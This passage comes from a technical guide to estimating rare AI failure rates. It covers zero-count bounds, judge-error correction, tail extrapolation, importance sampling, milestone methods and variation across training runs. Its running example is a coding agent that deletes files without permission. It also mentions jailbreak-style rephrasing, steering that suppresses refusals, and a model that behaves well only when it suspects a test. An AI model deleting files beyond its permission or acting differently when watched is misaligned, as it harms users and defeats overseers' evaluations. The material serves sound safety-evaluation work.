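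The change in settings can shift the rate considerably. When Blackwell and colleagues moved GPT-3.5 Turbo from its default settings to temperature zero with a fixed seed, its score on 5,760 questions about compass directions rose from 0.55 to 0.59. Suppose that each of the coding agent's deletions depends on a single token, which the agent picks 60% of the time on the five sensitive tasks. At temperature zero it would pick that token every time, and the measured rate would rise from 3% to 5%. If the probability were 40%, the agent would never pick the token at temperature zero. The test would show no deletions, although users at the normal temperature would see them in 2% of tasks.

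Turning down the temperature removes W, but the variation between tasks remains and can grow. With five tasks at 100% and 95 at 0%, the clustered standard error is 2.2 points, compared with 1.31 before. When the behaviour depends on one token, a safer way to remove W is to read that token's probability directly from the model. This does not work for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

Even at temperature zero, a model can give different outputs to the same prompt, because rounding still varies with server load. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When they used software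 that does the arithmetic in the same order regardless of load, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the fastest version of that software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

The service hosting a model can also affect its score. Blackwell and colleagues ran nominally the same version of GPT-3.5 Turbo 90 times through each of two services, and it scored 0.833 through Microsoft's and 0.840 through OpenAI's. The difference is small, but chance would not easily explain it.

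Among Larsen's models, 5% to 12% of requests still had flips at temperature zero. The judge caused some of these flips. One model gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, and the judge still gave mixed labels for nine of those requests. An evaluator who sees a flip at temperature zero should check whether the text changed before attributing it to the model.

### When the count is zero

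A test often finds no instance of the behaviour. Every prompt average is then zero, so the standard error in step 5 is also zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. That interval is wrong, because a rare behaviour can fail to appear by chance.

The exact binomial calculation gives a sensible bound. If the true rate is p, the chance that N independent samples contain no event is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

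upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

For N = 1,000 the bound is 0.30%. For large N it is close to 3/N, so ten times as many clean samples lower it by a factor of ten. If the test finds k events, the upper bound is the p that solves

Σ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, with i running from 0 to k

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. Software that reports a two-sided 95% interval puts only 2.5% in each tail, and its upper limit after 1,000 clean samples is 0.37%.

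Chandrahas (2026) includes the exact interval in *evalci*, a software library for analysing evaluations, and warns that the interval assumes independent outcomes. For related samples, the library resamples whole clusters. This is usually good practice, but it cannot help here because resampling 100 clusters of zeros always gives zero.

Suppose the evaluator runs 100 tasks ten times each and finds no deletions. If the agent either always or never deletes files on a given task, the nine repeat attempts add no information. The evaluator then has 100 independent observations, and the 95% upper bound on the deletion rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 3.0%. If the agent instead deletes files in 60% of attempts at sensitive tasks, as before, ten attempts at such a task would almost certainly produce a deletion. The evaluator could then say with 95% confidence that fewer than 3.0% of tasks are sensitive,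 which puts the overall rate below 1.8%. The evaluator cannot tell from the absence of deletions which case applies.

The 3.0% bound, which counts each task once, is valid in every case because the chance that all ten attempts at a task are clean is never higher than the chance that the first one is. The 0.30% bound is valid for the average rate on these 100 tasks, but not for D. To get 0.30% for D, the evaluator needs clean results on 1,000 different tasks. Showing in this way that a behaviour occurs in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks would take about 300,000 clean tasks, so researchers use extrapolation for very rare behaviours.

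### Correcting for the judge

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can undo the bias by solving the first section's formula for the true rate. With s for the share of true cases that the judge catches and f for the share of clean samples that it wrongly flags, the result is

corrected rate = (flagged share − f)/(s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for a language model's failure rate, provided that s is greater than f.

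Suppose the coding agent's judge, with s = 0.90 and f = 0.02 as before, flags 46 of 1,000 different tasks. The corrected rate is (0.046 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 2.95%. About 27 of the 46 flags are real deletions and 19 are false alarms.

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate s and f by comparing the judge's marks with people's, and this adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate. With p for that rate, q for the flagged share, N₀ for the number of clean samples that people labelled, and N₁ for the number of true cases, it is

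[q(1 − q)/N + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/N₀ + p² s(1 − s)/N₁] / (s − f)²

If the evaluator knew s and f exactly, the standard error in the example would be 0.75 points. It rises to 0.90 with 100 labelled deletions and 1,000 labelled clean tasks, and to 1.7 with 100 of each, in which case the 95% interval for the rate includes zero. When the behaviour is rare, nearly all samples are clean, so a small error in f affects the estimate much more than a small error in s. Most of the human labelling should therefore go to clean samples. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten cases of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest of the labelling.

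This formula treats the N samples as independent. If they come in clusters, the evaluator can simulate the uncertainty, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does for a judge model that compares points from different reviewers of scientific papers. Each of 10,000 rounds redraws the 82 papers with replacement, redraws the judge's two error rates from the range consistent with the human labels, and applies the correction. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. For the coding agent, the evaluator would redraw tasks instead of papers.

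The correction also assumes that s and f are the same in the test as in the labelled set. But a judge that reliably spots a command to delete a folder may miss a script that overwrites a file. If most of the labelled cases are obvious, like the folder command, and most of the test cases are not, the corrected rate will be too low.

When a judge is weak, the correction divides by a value of s − f close to zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the interval can widen sharply. If the flagged share falls below f, the corrected rate is negative. Evaluators usually report this as zero, which means only that false alarms could account for every flag.

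Missed cases matter most when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic judge for customer-service agents that caught roughly a fifth of the known kinds of defect and flagged none in one set of conversations. The paper concludes that a flagged rate near zero is uninformative about the true rate. That is fair when nobody has measured s, the share of individual cases the judge catches, as in that study. If s is known, a result with no flags still sets a limit on the true rate, though a weaker one. After 1,000 independent samples without a flag, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the flagged share is below 0.30%. If the judge catches a fifth of deletions, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%.

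Better judging and more samples bring the estimate closer to p(h), the rate of the checkpoint under test. The variance formula has no term for differences between training runs, so no number of samples from one checkpoint can measure them.

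## Estimating behaviours too rare to observe in a test

The rarer a behaviour is, the more tasks an evaluator must run to estimate its rate by counting. By the zero-count bound, showing with 95% confidence that a coding agent deletes files without permission in fewer than one task in a million takes about three million tasks with no such deletions. Measuring a rate of one in a million with a standard error of a tenth of the rate takes about 100 deletions, and so about 100 million tasks. Popular models receive billions of queries a day, so a one-in-a-million behaviour that never appeared in testing could still occur thousands of times daily.

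The methods in this section need far fewer samples than repeated sampling does, but they rely on assumptions that a test can only partly check. Like repeated sampling, they estimate the behaviour of only one checkpoint, so they cannot detect failures that occur in a small fraction of training runs.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues use each test query's elicitation probability, its chance of producing the behaviour, to forecast how risky the worst query will be in a much larger set. Their method has five steps:

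1. Draw m queries from the distribution that users' queries will follow.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, and convert the result back to a probability.

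The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the test. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so −log n = aQ(n) + b, and

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Since −log p = e^(−ψ), the elicitation probability at that point satisfies

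−log p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −log p by the same factor, 10^(1/a), which is below 1. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. The largest of many independent draws tends to follow one of three families of distributions. For one of these, the Gumbel, log S is close to a straight line at high values.

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 queries. The ten highest scores then run from about the 1-in-100 query to the 1-in-1,000 query. If these two have elicitation probabilities of 0.1% and 1%, −log p falls from 6.91 to 4.61, which is a factor of two thirds, and the line continues like this:

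| Query | −log p | p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% | Forecast |

The 13% forecast is for the riskiest of 100,000 queries and is far above the checkpoint rate. If we average along the line, all queries riskier than the 1-in-1,000 query would together add only about 25 events per million queries to the checkpoint rate.

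The forecast is also sensitive to small errors in the test. If the 1-in-1,000 query had an elicitation probability of 2% instead of 1%, the forecast for the 1-in-100,000 query would be 29%. If the probability were 0.5%, it would be 4%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on misuse. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each (the model before post-training). In most experiments, the "behaviour" was one fixed sentence that answers the question, because the evaluator can read its probability from the model in a single pass. Other experiments used the probability of a key word within that sentence, or the share of sampled responses that contained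 the key word.

The researchers used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The straight-line forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Forecasts from a log-normal fit, which assumes that all the scores follow a bell curve, were off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases with the straight line and in 72% with the log-normal fit.

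The straight-line forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other forecasts must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Increasing the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude.

Measuring the probability of one fixed sentence misses responses that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for the key word. The average forecast error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but these probabilities were much higher than those of fixed sentences, and the forecasts still missed by 17 percentage points.

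They also wrote 100,000 system prompts and measured how often each led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions, such as one that gave the model more power. The average error in forecasting the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. The gap was smaller, 0.14 compared with 0.18, when no test prompt had a probability above 50%, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

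The forecast did worse in an independent test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, and scored each prompt by the probability that the model's response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion weights. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others. The result was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, although the second set was only about eight times as large.

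Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to three causes. The first is chance in the highest test scores, which tends to make the forecast too high when it uses ten scores. That fits the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were too high about twice as often as too low. The second is curvature. If the true line bends towards higher risk, a straight line gives a forecast that is too low. The third, and most dangerous, is a kind of query that the test never included. If one coding task in 10,000 belongs to a kind that nearly always leads to a deletion, a 1,000-task test has a 90% chance of containing none. A deployment of 100,000 tasks would contain about ten, and no line fitted to the other tasks' scores would predict them.

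The proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model until the forecast fits. The version that changes the model least reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. Because fine-tuning creates a new checkpoint, a developer who wants the better forecast has to release the fine-tuned model.

### Making the behaviour common and correcting for it

Importance sampling avoids extrapolation by producing the behaviour on purpose. The evaluator draws k samples from a modified source in which the behaviour is common, then weights each one by how much less likely it was under the original:

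estimate = (1/k) × Σ wᵢyᵢ, with wᵢ = P(sample i under the original) / P(sample i under the modified source)

Here yᵢ is the judge's mark, 1 or 0. The weights cancel the effect of the modification, so the estimate is right on average, as long as the modified source can produce everything the original can.

Suppose a coding agent deletes files in one in a million attempts at a task. The evaluator modifies the agent so that it deletes files in 10% of attempts, making each possible attempt with a deletion 100,000 times as likely as before. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 100 end in a deletion, and each is given a weight of 1/100,000 to correct for the modification. The weights add up to about 1/1,000, and dividing by the 1,000 attempts gives an estimate of one in a million, with a standard error of about a tenth of that. Counting deletions by the unmodified agent would have taken 100 million attempts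 to be as precise. Real weights are less uniform, and when a few are very large, the estimate depends mostly on those few.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply this to harmful answers. They create the modified model by steering, that is, adding a vector to the model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse. To keep the weights stable, they can mix in the original model's word choices or switch to the original model after the first few words. On 313 harmful requests, the estimates for five open models broadly matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

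Many requests had a small probability of getting a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave one to 1.6% of the requests at temperature zero, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 random samples per request. Angell and colleagues also had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, rephrasing raised the probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond to users who word the request differently.

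They then used the estimates for 30% of the rephrased requests to forecast the worst of the remaining 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. But this was an easy test because the split was random. Nearly every original request had rephrasings in both parts, so the forecasts were not tested on new kinds of request.

Steering requires access to the model's weights, so an outside evaluator usually cannot use this method on a commercial model. It is also harder to apply to agents, because the importance weight is a product of one ratio per token, and over hundreds of steps that product can vary greatly. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering.

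Judge errors are a bigger problem here than in ordinary sampling. In the coding example, the 100 real deletions have a combined weight of 0.001. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless attempt with a weight of 1, the estimate rises to about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times too high. An evaluator should therefore have people check the flagged samples with the largest weights.

### Estimating without an example of the failure

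Importance sampling has to find cases of the behaviour, which may be impossible if they are rare enough or well hidden. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) instead proposes estimating the probability from the model's internal structure. Its main example is an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest something catastrophic. Suppose a detector counts a suggestion as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all strongly active, and each is strongly active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability that the detector counts a suggestion as catastrophic is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, and calculating it doesn't require finding a catastrophic input.

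This estimate assumes that the features activate independently. If a single cause activated all 20 features on one input in a million, the true probability would be at least 10⁻⁶, and the estimate would be too low by at least 34 orders of magnitude. The programme therefore looks for better descriptions of how activations vary together. One approach approximates the first layer's activations with a multivariate bell curve, then finds the bell curve that best fits each later layer in turn, up to the output.

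One motivation is to detect a model that behaves well whenever it classifies its situation as a possible test. Such a model would presumably misclassify its situation occasionally, so its probability of catastrophic behaviour should be higher than an honest model's, even if no search ever finds an example. A rough estimate of that probability could be enough to distinguish the two models. At the time of that proposal, the Alignment Research Center's methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments.

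Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, of the same organisation, report the comparison in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used very small models with one, two or four layers and asked how often a random input makes a given token the most probable next one. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions. They selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had a budget of 65,536 model runs, too few to estimate such probabilities by counting how often the token came out on top.

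The importance sampling methods search for inputs that favour the target token. The main alternative, a form of activation extrapolation, splits the model's final internal state on each input into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial states. The estimate comes from counting how many of these would produce the token. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

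That result may not hold for larger models. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that gives a particular output is practically impossible, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. Nobody knows whether dangerous behaviours in large models resemble this case.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that Wu and Hilton's measure of error is undefined for estimates of exactly zero, which several of the compared methods often return. To get around this, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not have in practice. Parulekar and Liu replaced the measure with one that can handle zeros and lets the user choose how much more heavily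 to penalise underestimates than overestimates.

The ranking of the methods depended on how heavily underestimates were penalised relative to overestimates. Wu and Hilton's activation method tends to overestimate rare events because it treats uncorrelated parts of the activations as independent, which they may not be. When the two penalties were roughly equal, a new method by Parulekar and Liu was more accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalised heavily, the older method's tendency to overestimate could give it the better score. Overestimating is usually the less harmful mistake when a release decision concerns a catastrophic behaviour. Like Wu and Hilton's study, Parulekar and Liu's covers only small models and single tokens.

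### Breaking a rare event into stages

Parulekar and Liu's new method is a form of splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. The evaluator draws random inputs, keeps the 10% that come closest to the event, generates new inputs that come at least as close, and again keeps the closest 10%. If it takes six such stages to reach the event, its probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

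Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use splitting without access to a model's weights. They tried it on ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 queries per estimate. They studied very long and very repetitive responses, but tested the commercial models only for length. Length suits the method because it can be scored at every stage. For a behaviour that either happens or does not, such as an unauthorised deletion, the evaluator would have to invent a measure of how close the agent came.

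The prompts are also artificial. A program turns random numbers into strings of tokens, and the probability is for prompts generated this way. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

For agents, the stages can be steps of the task. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a milestone method to estimate how often an agent can complete a dangerous task. The evaluator divides the task into milestones, starts the agent from each one in turn, measures how often it reaches the next, and multiplies these rates.

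Suppose a coding agent must obtain administrator rights before it can delete a protected file. It obtains them in 5% of attempts and deletes the file in 5% of those, so the true deletion rate is 0.25%. With 100 complete attempts, the standard error is 0.50 percentage points, and the evaluator will most likely see no deletions. If the evaluator instead runs 100 attempts at each stage, the standard error is 0.16 percentage points.

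The milestone method loses its advantage if the agent can reach the goal without passing the milestones, because the estimate leaves out those successes. If the agent deletes the file in a further 0.5% of attempts by tricking a backup program, the true rate is 0.75%, but the milestone estimate stays at 0.25%. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) found that the method underestimates true success rates on many realistic tasks because its assumptions are too restrictive.

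Phuong and colleagues also proposed a fallback, called expert best-of-N, for milestones that the agent never reaches. At each step, the agent proposes several actions, and an expert checks them from most to least probable and picks the first useful one. If that is the i-th action, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). Even when the agent's first proposal is always right, this factor is one half at each step, so a ten-step task that the agent never fails gets an estimate of 1/1,024. Højmark and colleagues found that this method underestimated success on every task they tried, and by more than the milestone method did.

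Both methods reduce variance, so their results can look precise while being far too low. For a dangerous ability, an estimate that is too low understates the risk. A milestone estimate is safest treated as a rough lower bound, unless the task can be completed in only one way.

### Checking the assumptions

An evaluator can partly test whether the observed tail resembles the rest. With 10,000 queries, they can fit the line to 1,000, compare its forecast with the worst of the other 9,000, and repeat this with different subsets. If the forecasts are consistently too low, either the relationship isn't linear or the small sets are missing a kind of query. If the forecasts are accurate, the line holds for a ninefold extrapolation, which is only weak evidence that it holds for a thousandfold one. Jones and colleagues never tested extrapolations beyond about three orders of magnitude, because checking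 a forecast for a billion queries would require running a billion queries.

Ensuring that test queries match real ones is harder. Suppose one test task in 10,000 asks the coding agent to free disk space, and the agent deletes files in 1% of those tasks. Such requests then account for one deletion per million tasks. If a new feature makes them 100 times as common, they will account for 100 per million, even though the model hasn't changed. People who want a harmful answer also change their queries when an attempt fails, so even a large sample of past queries may not represent the next attack.

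Rare events make this problem worse because two distributions can be almost identical overall but differ greatly in their tails. Schwarzer and Niekum demonstrated a less extreme case with a model that had to keep a password secret. When they fitted the line only to the mildest kind of attack and used it to forecast the others, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast with real queries during deployment, which would at least reveal gradual changes.

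Every estimate in this section assumes fixed weights. Eshra and colleagues found that tail probabilities differed substantially between models given the same distribution of prompts. They did not compare repeated training runs of one recipe, so their result does not show how much tail probabilities vary from run to run.

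## Choosing a set of checkpoints or training runs

To find out how much a rate varies between training runs, an evaluator has to test several checkpoints, and the measured variation depends on how those checkpoints were produced. Using neighbouring snapshots of one run takes the least compute. An evaluator can also repeat the post-training of one base model with new seeds, repeat the pretraining as well, or train on altered data. The compute times below are for the billion-weight models of Chang and colleagues, in hours on one Nvidia H200 chip.

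| Set | What varies | What stays shared | Cost of each extra checkpoint | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring snapshots of one run | The last stretch of training | Everything before it | About 2 hours, all for testing | How much the rate depends on exactly when training stopped |
| New post-training seeds on one base model | Chance in post-training | The base model and all the data | About 30 hours, plus testing | What this post-training tends to produce from this base model |
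| New pretraining runs | Chance in both phases | The data and the procedure | About 775 hours, plus testing | What the whole recipe tends to produce |
| Altered data | Chance in both phases, and the data | The procedure | About 775 hours, plus testing and preparing the data | What a family of similar recipes tends to produce |

Snapshots take little extra compute only if they come from the end of post-training, because a pretraining snapshot needs its own post-training before anyone can test whether it refuses requests.

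The set of runs should vary only what will vary among the models of interest, so the broadest set is not always the right one. A recipe includes its starting model, so if the coding agent's developer adapts the same base model for every customer, new post-training seeds cover all the training randomness that customers are exposed to. New pretraining runs would add variation that no customer will encounter. But if the next version will start from a new base model, post-training seeds alone leave out a large part of the uncertainty.

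One pretraining run takes as much compute as 25 post-training runs, so few evaluators have enough compute for several. Chang and colleagues took their 75 base models from DataDecide, a public suite of pretraining runs. Training those 75 again would have taken about 56,000 chip-hours, five times as many as their whole study used. Larger models need far more compute. When another team pretrained ten models of 7 billion weights, each took about 15,000 chip-hours on A100s, an older chip.

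Another suite besides PolyPythias is MultiBERTs, which repeats the pretraining of BERT, an older kind of text model. Neither suite includes models trained to refuse, so an evaluator studying refusals has to do the post-training themselves. Runs in a suite can also differ in length, so this is worth checking. Below a billion weights, some DataDecide runs continued far past their planned end and others stopped there. Chang and colleagues therefore had to compare those models at a common step, where their learning rates may have differed.

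### How much a new pretraining run changes

Each DataDecide run at the one-billion-parameter size trains on 100 billion tokens, and its seed sets the initial weights and the order of the data. Chang and colleagues gave each of their 150 models (two safety-trained copies of every base model) 3,212 prompts that disguise a harmful request, and sampled 20 responses to each prompt. A judge model classified each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, so every model has one non-refusal rate per prompt.

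To compare two models, they correlated these rates across prompts. With only 20 samples per prompt, even two identical models would not correlate at 1, so the researchers corrected for sampling noise:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

Here r is the observed correlation, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how well each model's rates agree between two halves of its samples. Two copies of one base model typically had r = 0.930, and each model's ρ was about 0.945, which gives 0.984.

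| What two models share | Corrected correlation | If a prompt works at least 90% of the time on one model, chance that it does on the other | If one attack leads another by 10 to 20 points on one model, chance that the order reverses on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Only the data | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Nearly all of the change comes with the new pretraining run, and new data adds little. The three correlations were in this order for all 25 bodies of text. The gap between the first two rows was about the same with different safety data. It was smaller but still present in 1,200 responses that two of the authors labelled by hand, so the judge's mistakes are unlikely to explain it.

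The attack that worked best on one checkpoint was still the best in 67% of pairs with a new post-training seed, but in only 27% of pairs with a new pretraining run. Even so, on the 10% of prompts that worked best against one model, a model from another pretraining run on the same data failed only about 7% less often. An attack that works well on one checkpoint is therefore evidence that other runs may be vulnerable too, but a ranking of attacks from one checkpoint is unreliable for other runs.

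The pattern is distinctive enough to identify a run. Using a model's rates on 50 random prompts, the researchers picked out the other model with the same base from 75 candidates 98% of the time. Identifying the data was harder. Even with almost all the prompts, they matched a model from an unfamiliar run to its body of text in only 24 of 50 cases.

### How often models fail, and on which prompts

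Data accounted for 49% of the variance in the overall failure rate, compared with 32% for the pretraining run (95% interval 16% to 59%) and 19% for the post-training seed (11% to 37%). So the data matters a good deal for how often a model fails, though it has very little effect on which prompts make it fail.

These results are compatible because an average discards the pattern across prompts, while a correlation discards the average. Suppose three coding agents each attempt the same 100 tasks many times:

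- Agent A deletes files in 60% of attempts at tasks 1 to 5 and never on the others, so its rate is 3%.
- Agent B does the same on tasks 6 to 10. Its rate is also 3%, but its per-task rates have a correlation with A's of about −0.05.
- Agent C deletes files in 20% of attempts at tasks 1 to 5. Its rate is only 1%, but its correlation with A is exactly 1.

New pretraining runs on the same data produce models somewhat like A and B, though far less extreme. New post-training seeds can produce models more like A and C. Chang and colleagues repeated the last stage of post-training with three seeds on another billion-weight model. The largest gap in refusal rate between seeds was 2.8 to 7.6 percentage points, depending on the source of the prompts, but the per-prompt correlations were between 0.981 and 0.989.

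An evaluator who wants to predict the number of deletions needs the deletion rates. An evaluator who plans to prevent deletions by blocking tasks needs to know which tasks each agent deletes files on, because blocking agent A's five tasks would not prevent agent B's deletions. After a new pretraining run, the evaluator has to search for such tasks again.

The split of variance also indicates roughly how precisely each set can estimate the overall rate. With the data fixed, 32 parts of the variance come from the pretraining run and 19 from the post-training seed, so repeated post-training of one base model shows only 37% of the variance between complete runs. One model's average non-refusal rate estimated the mean for its body of text with a standard error of 3.44 points, and using three pretraining runs reduced this to 1.99. If the same shares apply, three post-training seeds on one base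 model would reduce it only to about 3.0, and adding more seeds would not reduce it below 2.7.

An error of 3.44 points is serious when the bodies of text differ by about that much. Comparing two of them using one model for each gave the wrong order 23.4% of the time, taking the right order to be the one given by the average of all six models for each.

The wide intervals are one reason not to apply these shares to commercial models, and there are three others. The post-training in the study had no reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own sampled attempts, so chance may matter more in systems that use it. The models also failed on a large fraction of the prompts, and the pattern could differ for rare failures. Finally, the gap in correlation between sharing a base model and sharing only the data was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion,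 but these sizes cover too narrow a range to extrapolate to models hundreds of times larger.

How much of the variation comes from pretraining and how much from fine-tuning also depends on the behaviour. In suites such as MultiBERTs, a new fine-tuning seed changes more of a model's answers on ordinary language tasks than a new pretraining seed does.

### Why the same seed can give a different run

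Repeating a pretraining run with the same seed gives a different model because of tiny differences in the chips' arithmetic. Chang and colleagues repeated one of the DataDecide runs twice from the same initial weights. The repeats' final weights were about 94% as far from the original run's as those of a run with a different seed. After safety training, models from the same-seed runs correlated at 0.844 on average, compared with 0.814 for models from runs with different seeds.

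Two further runs shared only the initial weights or only the data order with the original, and neither detectably raised the correlation. On harmless prompts, runs with the same seed agreed slightly less than runs with different seeds (0.819 compared with 0.851). With so few base models, a difference of 0.03 may not mean much.

Post-training was far more repeatable. When the researchers repeated post-training for twelve models with the same base model and seed, changing only how the software divided the work among chips, the correlation between the old and new models was 0.9999. Repeating post-training with the same seed therefore produces almost a copy, whereas pretraining repeated that way gives an almost independent sample. An evaluator who forgets to change the post-training seed will get a set of models that hardly varies, and may wrongly conclude that the recipe is very consistent.

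Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, studied how such tiny differences grow. They took a pretraining checkpoint of a 77-million-parameter model, made a change of size 10⁻⁵ to its weights, and continued training the original and the altered version on identical data. When they made the change at step 2,000, the two versions' most probable next tokens differed 27% of the time after another 1,000 steps. When they made it at step 4,000, the tokens differed only 1% to 1.5% of the time.

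This was barely visible in the loss, where the average difference between the two versions was at most 0.06 nats (the usual unit of loss). On 200 questions with two possible answers each, the change at step 2,000 altered 28 answers but left accuracy at 56.0%, so 14 answers became right and 14 became wrong. Agents A and B differed in the same way, on a larger scale.

In a model with about 1.5 billion weights, the same kind of change led to only about 2.3% disagreement. But in that case Liu and colleagues were further training a finished model, so the smaller effect could be due to the stage of training instead of the model's size.

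These results suggest a compromise between snapshots and complete runs. An evaluator can take a snapshot from partway through a run and finish training from it several times with different data orders, repeating only the remaining training. This set misses any variation that arose before the branch point, so the variation it shows depends on where the run branches. Even a late branch can be informative. Chang and colleagues cite a study in which branches of one pretraining run that differed only in their last 1% of tokens still refused differently after identical post-training.

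### Can snapshots stand in for separate runs?

Snapshots are attractive because the developer has usually saved them already. The best evidence for using them comes from *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 20 models with a billion weights each, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders, and tested the models and their snapshots on a range of benchmarks. The training alone took about 23,000 chip-hours.

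For each benchmark, they calculated two kinds of noise, both as a standard deviation divided by the mean score. Snapshot noise is the variation among the last snapshots of one run. Run noise is the variation between runs in the average score of each run's last 20 snapshots. Benchmarks with more snapshot noise also tended to have more run noise. A straight line accounted for 82% of the variance (R² = 0.82) for runs with different initial weights and 86% (R² = 0.86) for runs with different data orders.

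Heineman and colleagues conclude that snapshot noise is a reasonable and much cheaper estimate of the noise from training. This is sound for comparing benchmarks, which is what they mainly use it for. It does not give an evaluator an error bar for a recipe, because R² stays the same if one of the two quantities is multiplied by any constant:

| Benchmark (hypothetical) | Snapshot noise | Run noise |
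|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Second | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Third | 1.0% | 3.0% |

Here R² is exactly 1, but an error bar based on snapshot noise would be three times too narrow. Part of the correlation may also come from the benchmarks. A test with few questions gives noisy scores in both comparisons, and dividing by a low mean score makes both figures larger.

The two kinds of noise are separate parts of the total. If a developer trains once and keeps the last checkpoint, the variance of its score is roughly

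Var(final score) = (run noise)² + (snapshot noise)²

with both noises in score units. Snapshots of one run can show only the second part. For the coding agent, the last 20 snapshots of a good run might all have rates close to 1% and give no hint of the bad run.

An evaluator could try to train several runs of a small model, measure both kinds of noise, and use their ratio to estimate one from the other in the large model. This assumes that the ratio is the same at both sizes. Heineman and colleagues trained repeated runs at only one size, so their results cannot confirm this assumption.

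Averaging the scores of several snapshots still reduces snapshot noise. Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict which of two training datasets would produce the better large model. Averaging scores over the final snapshots of both the small and the large models raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3% when models were compared by their average score across 30 tasks.

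### Checking snapshots for a trend

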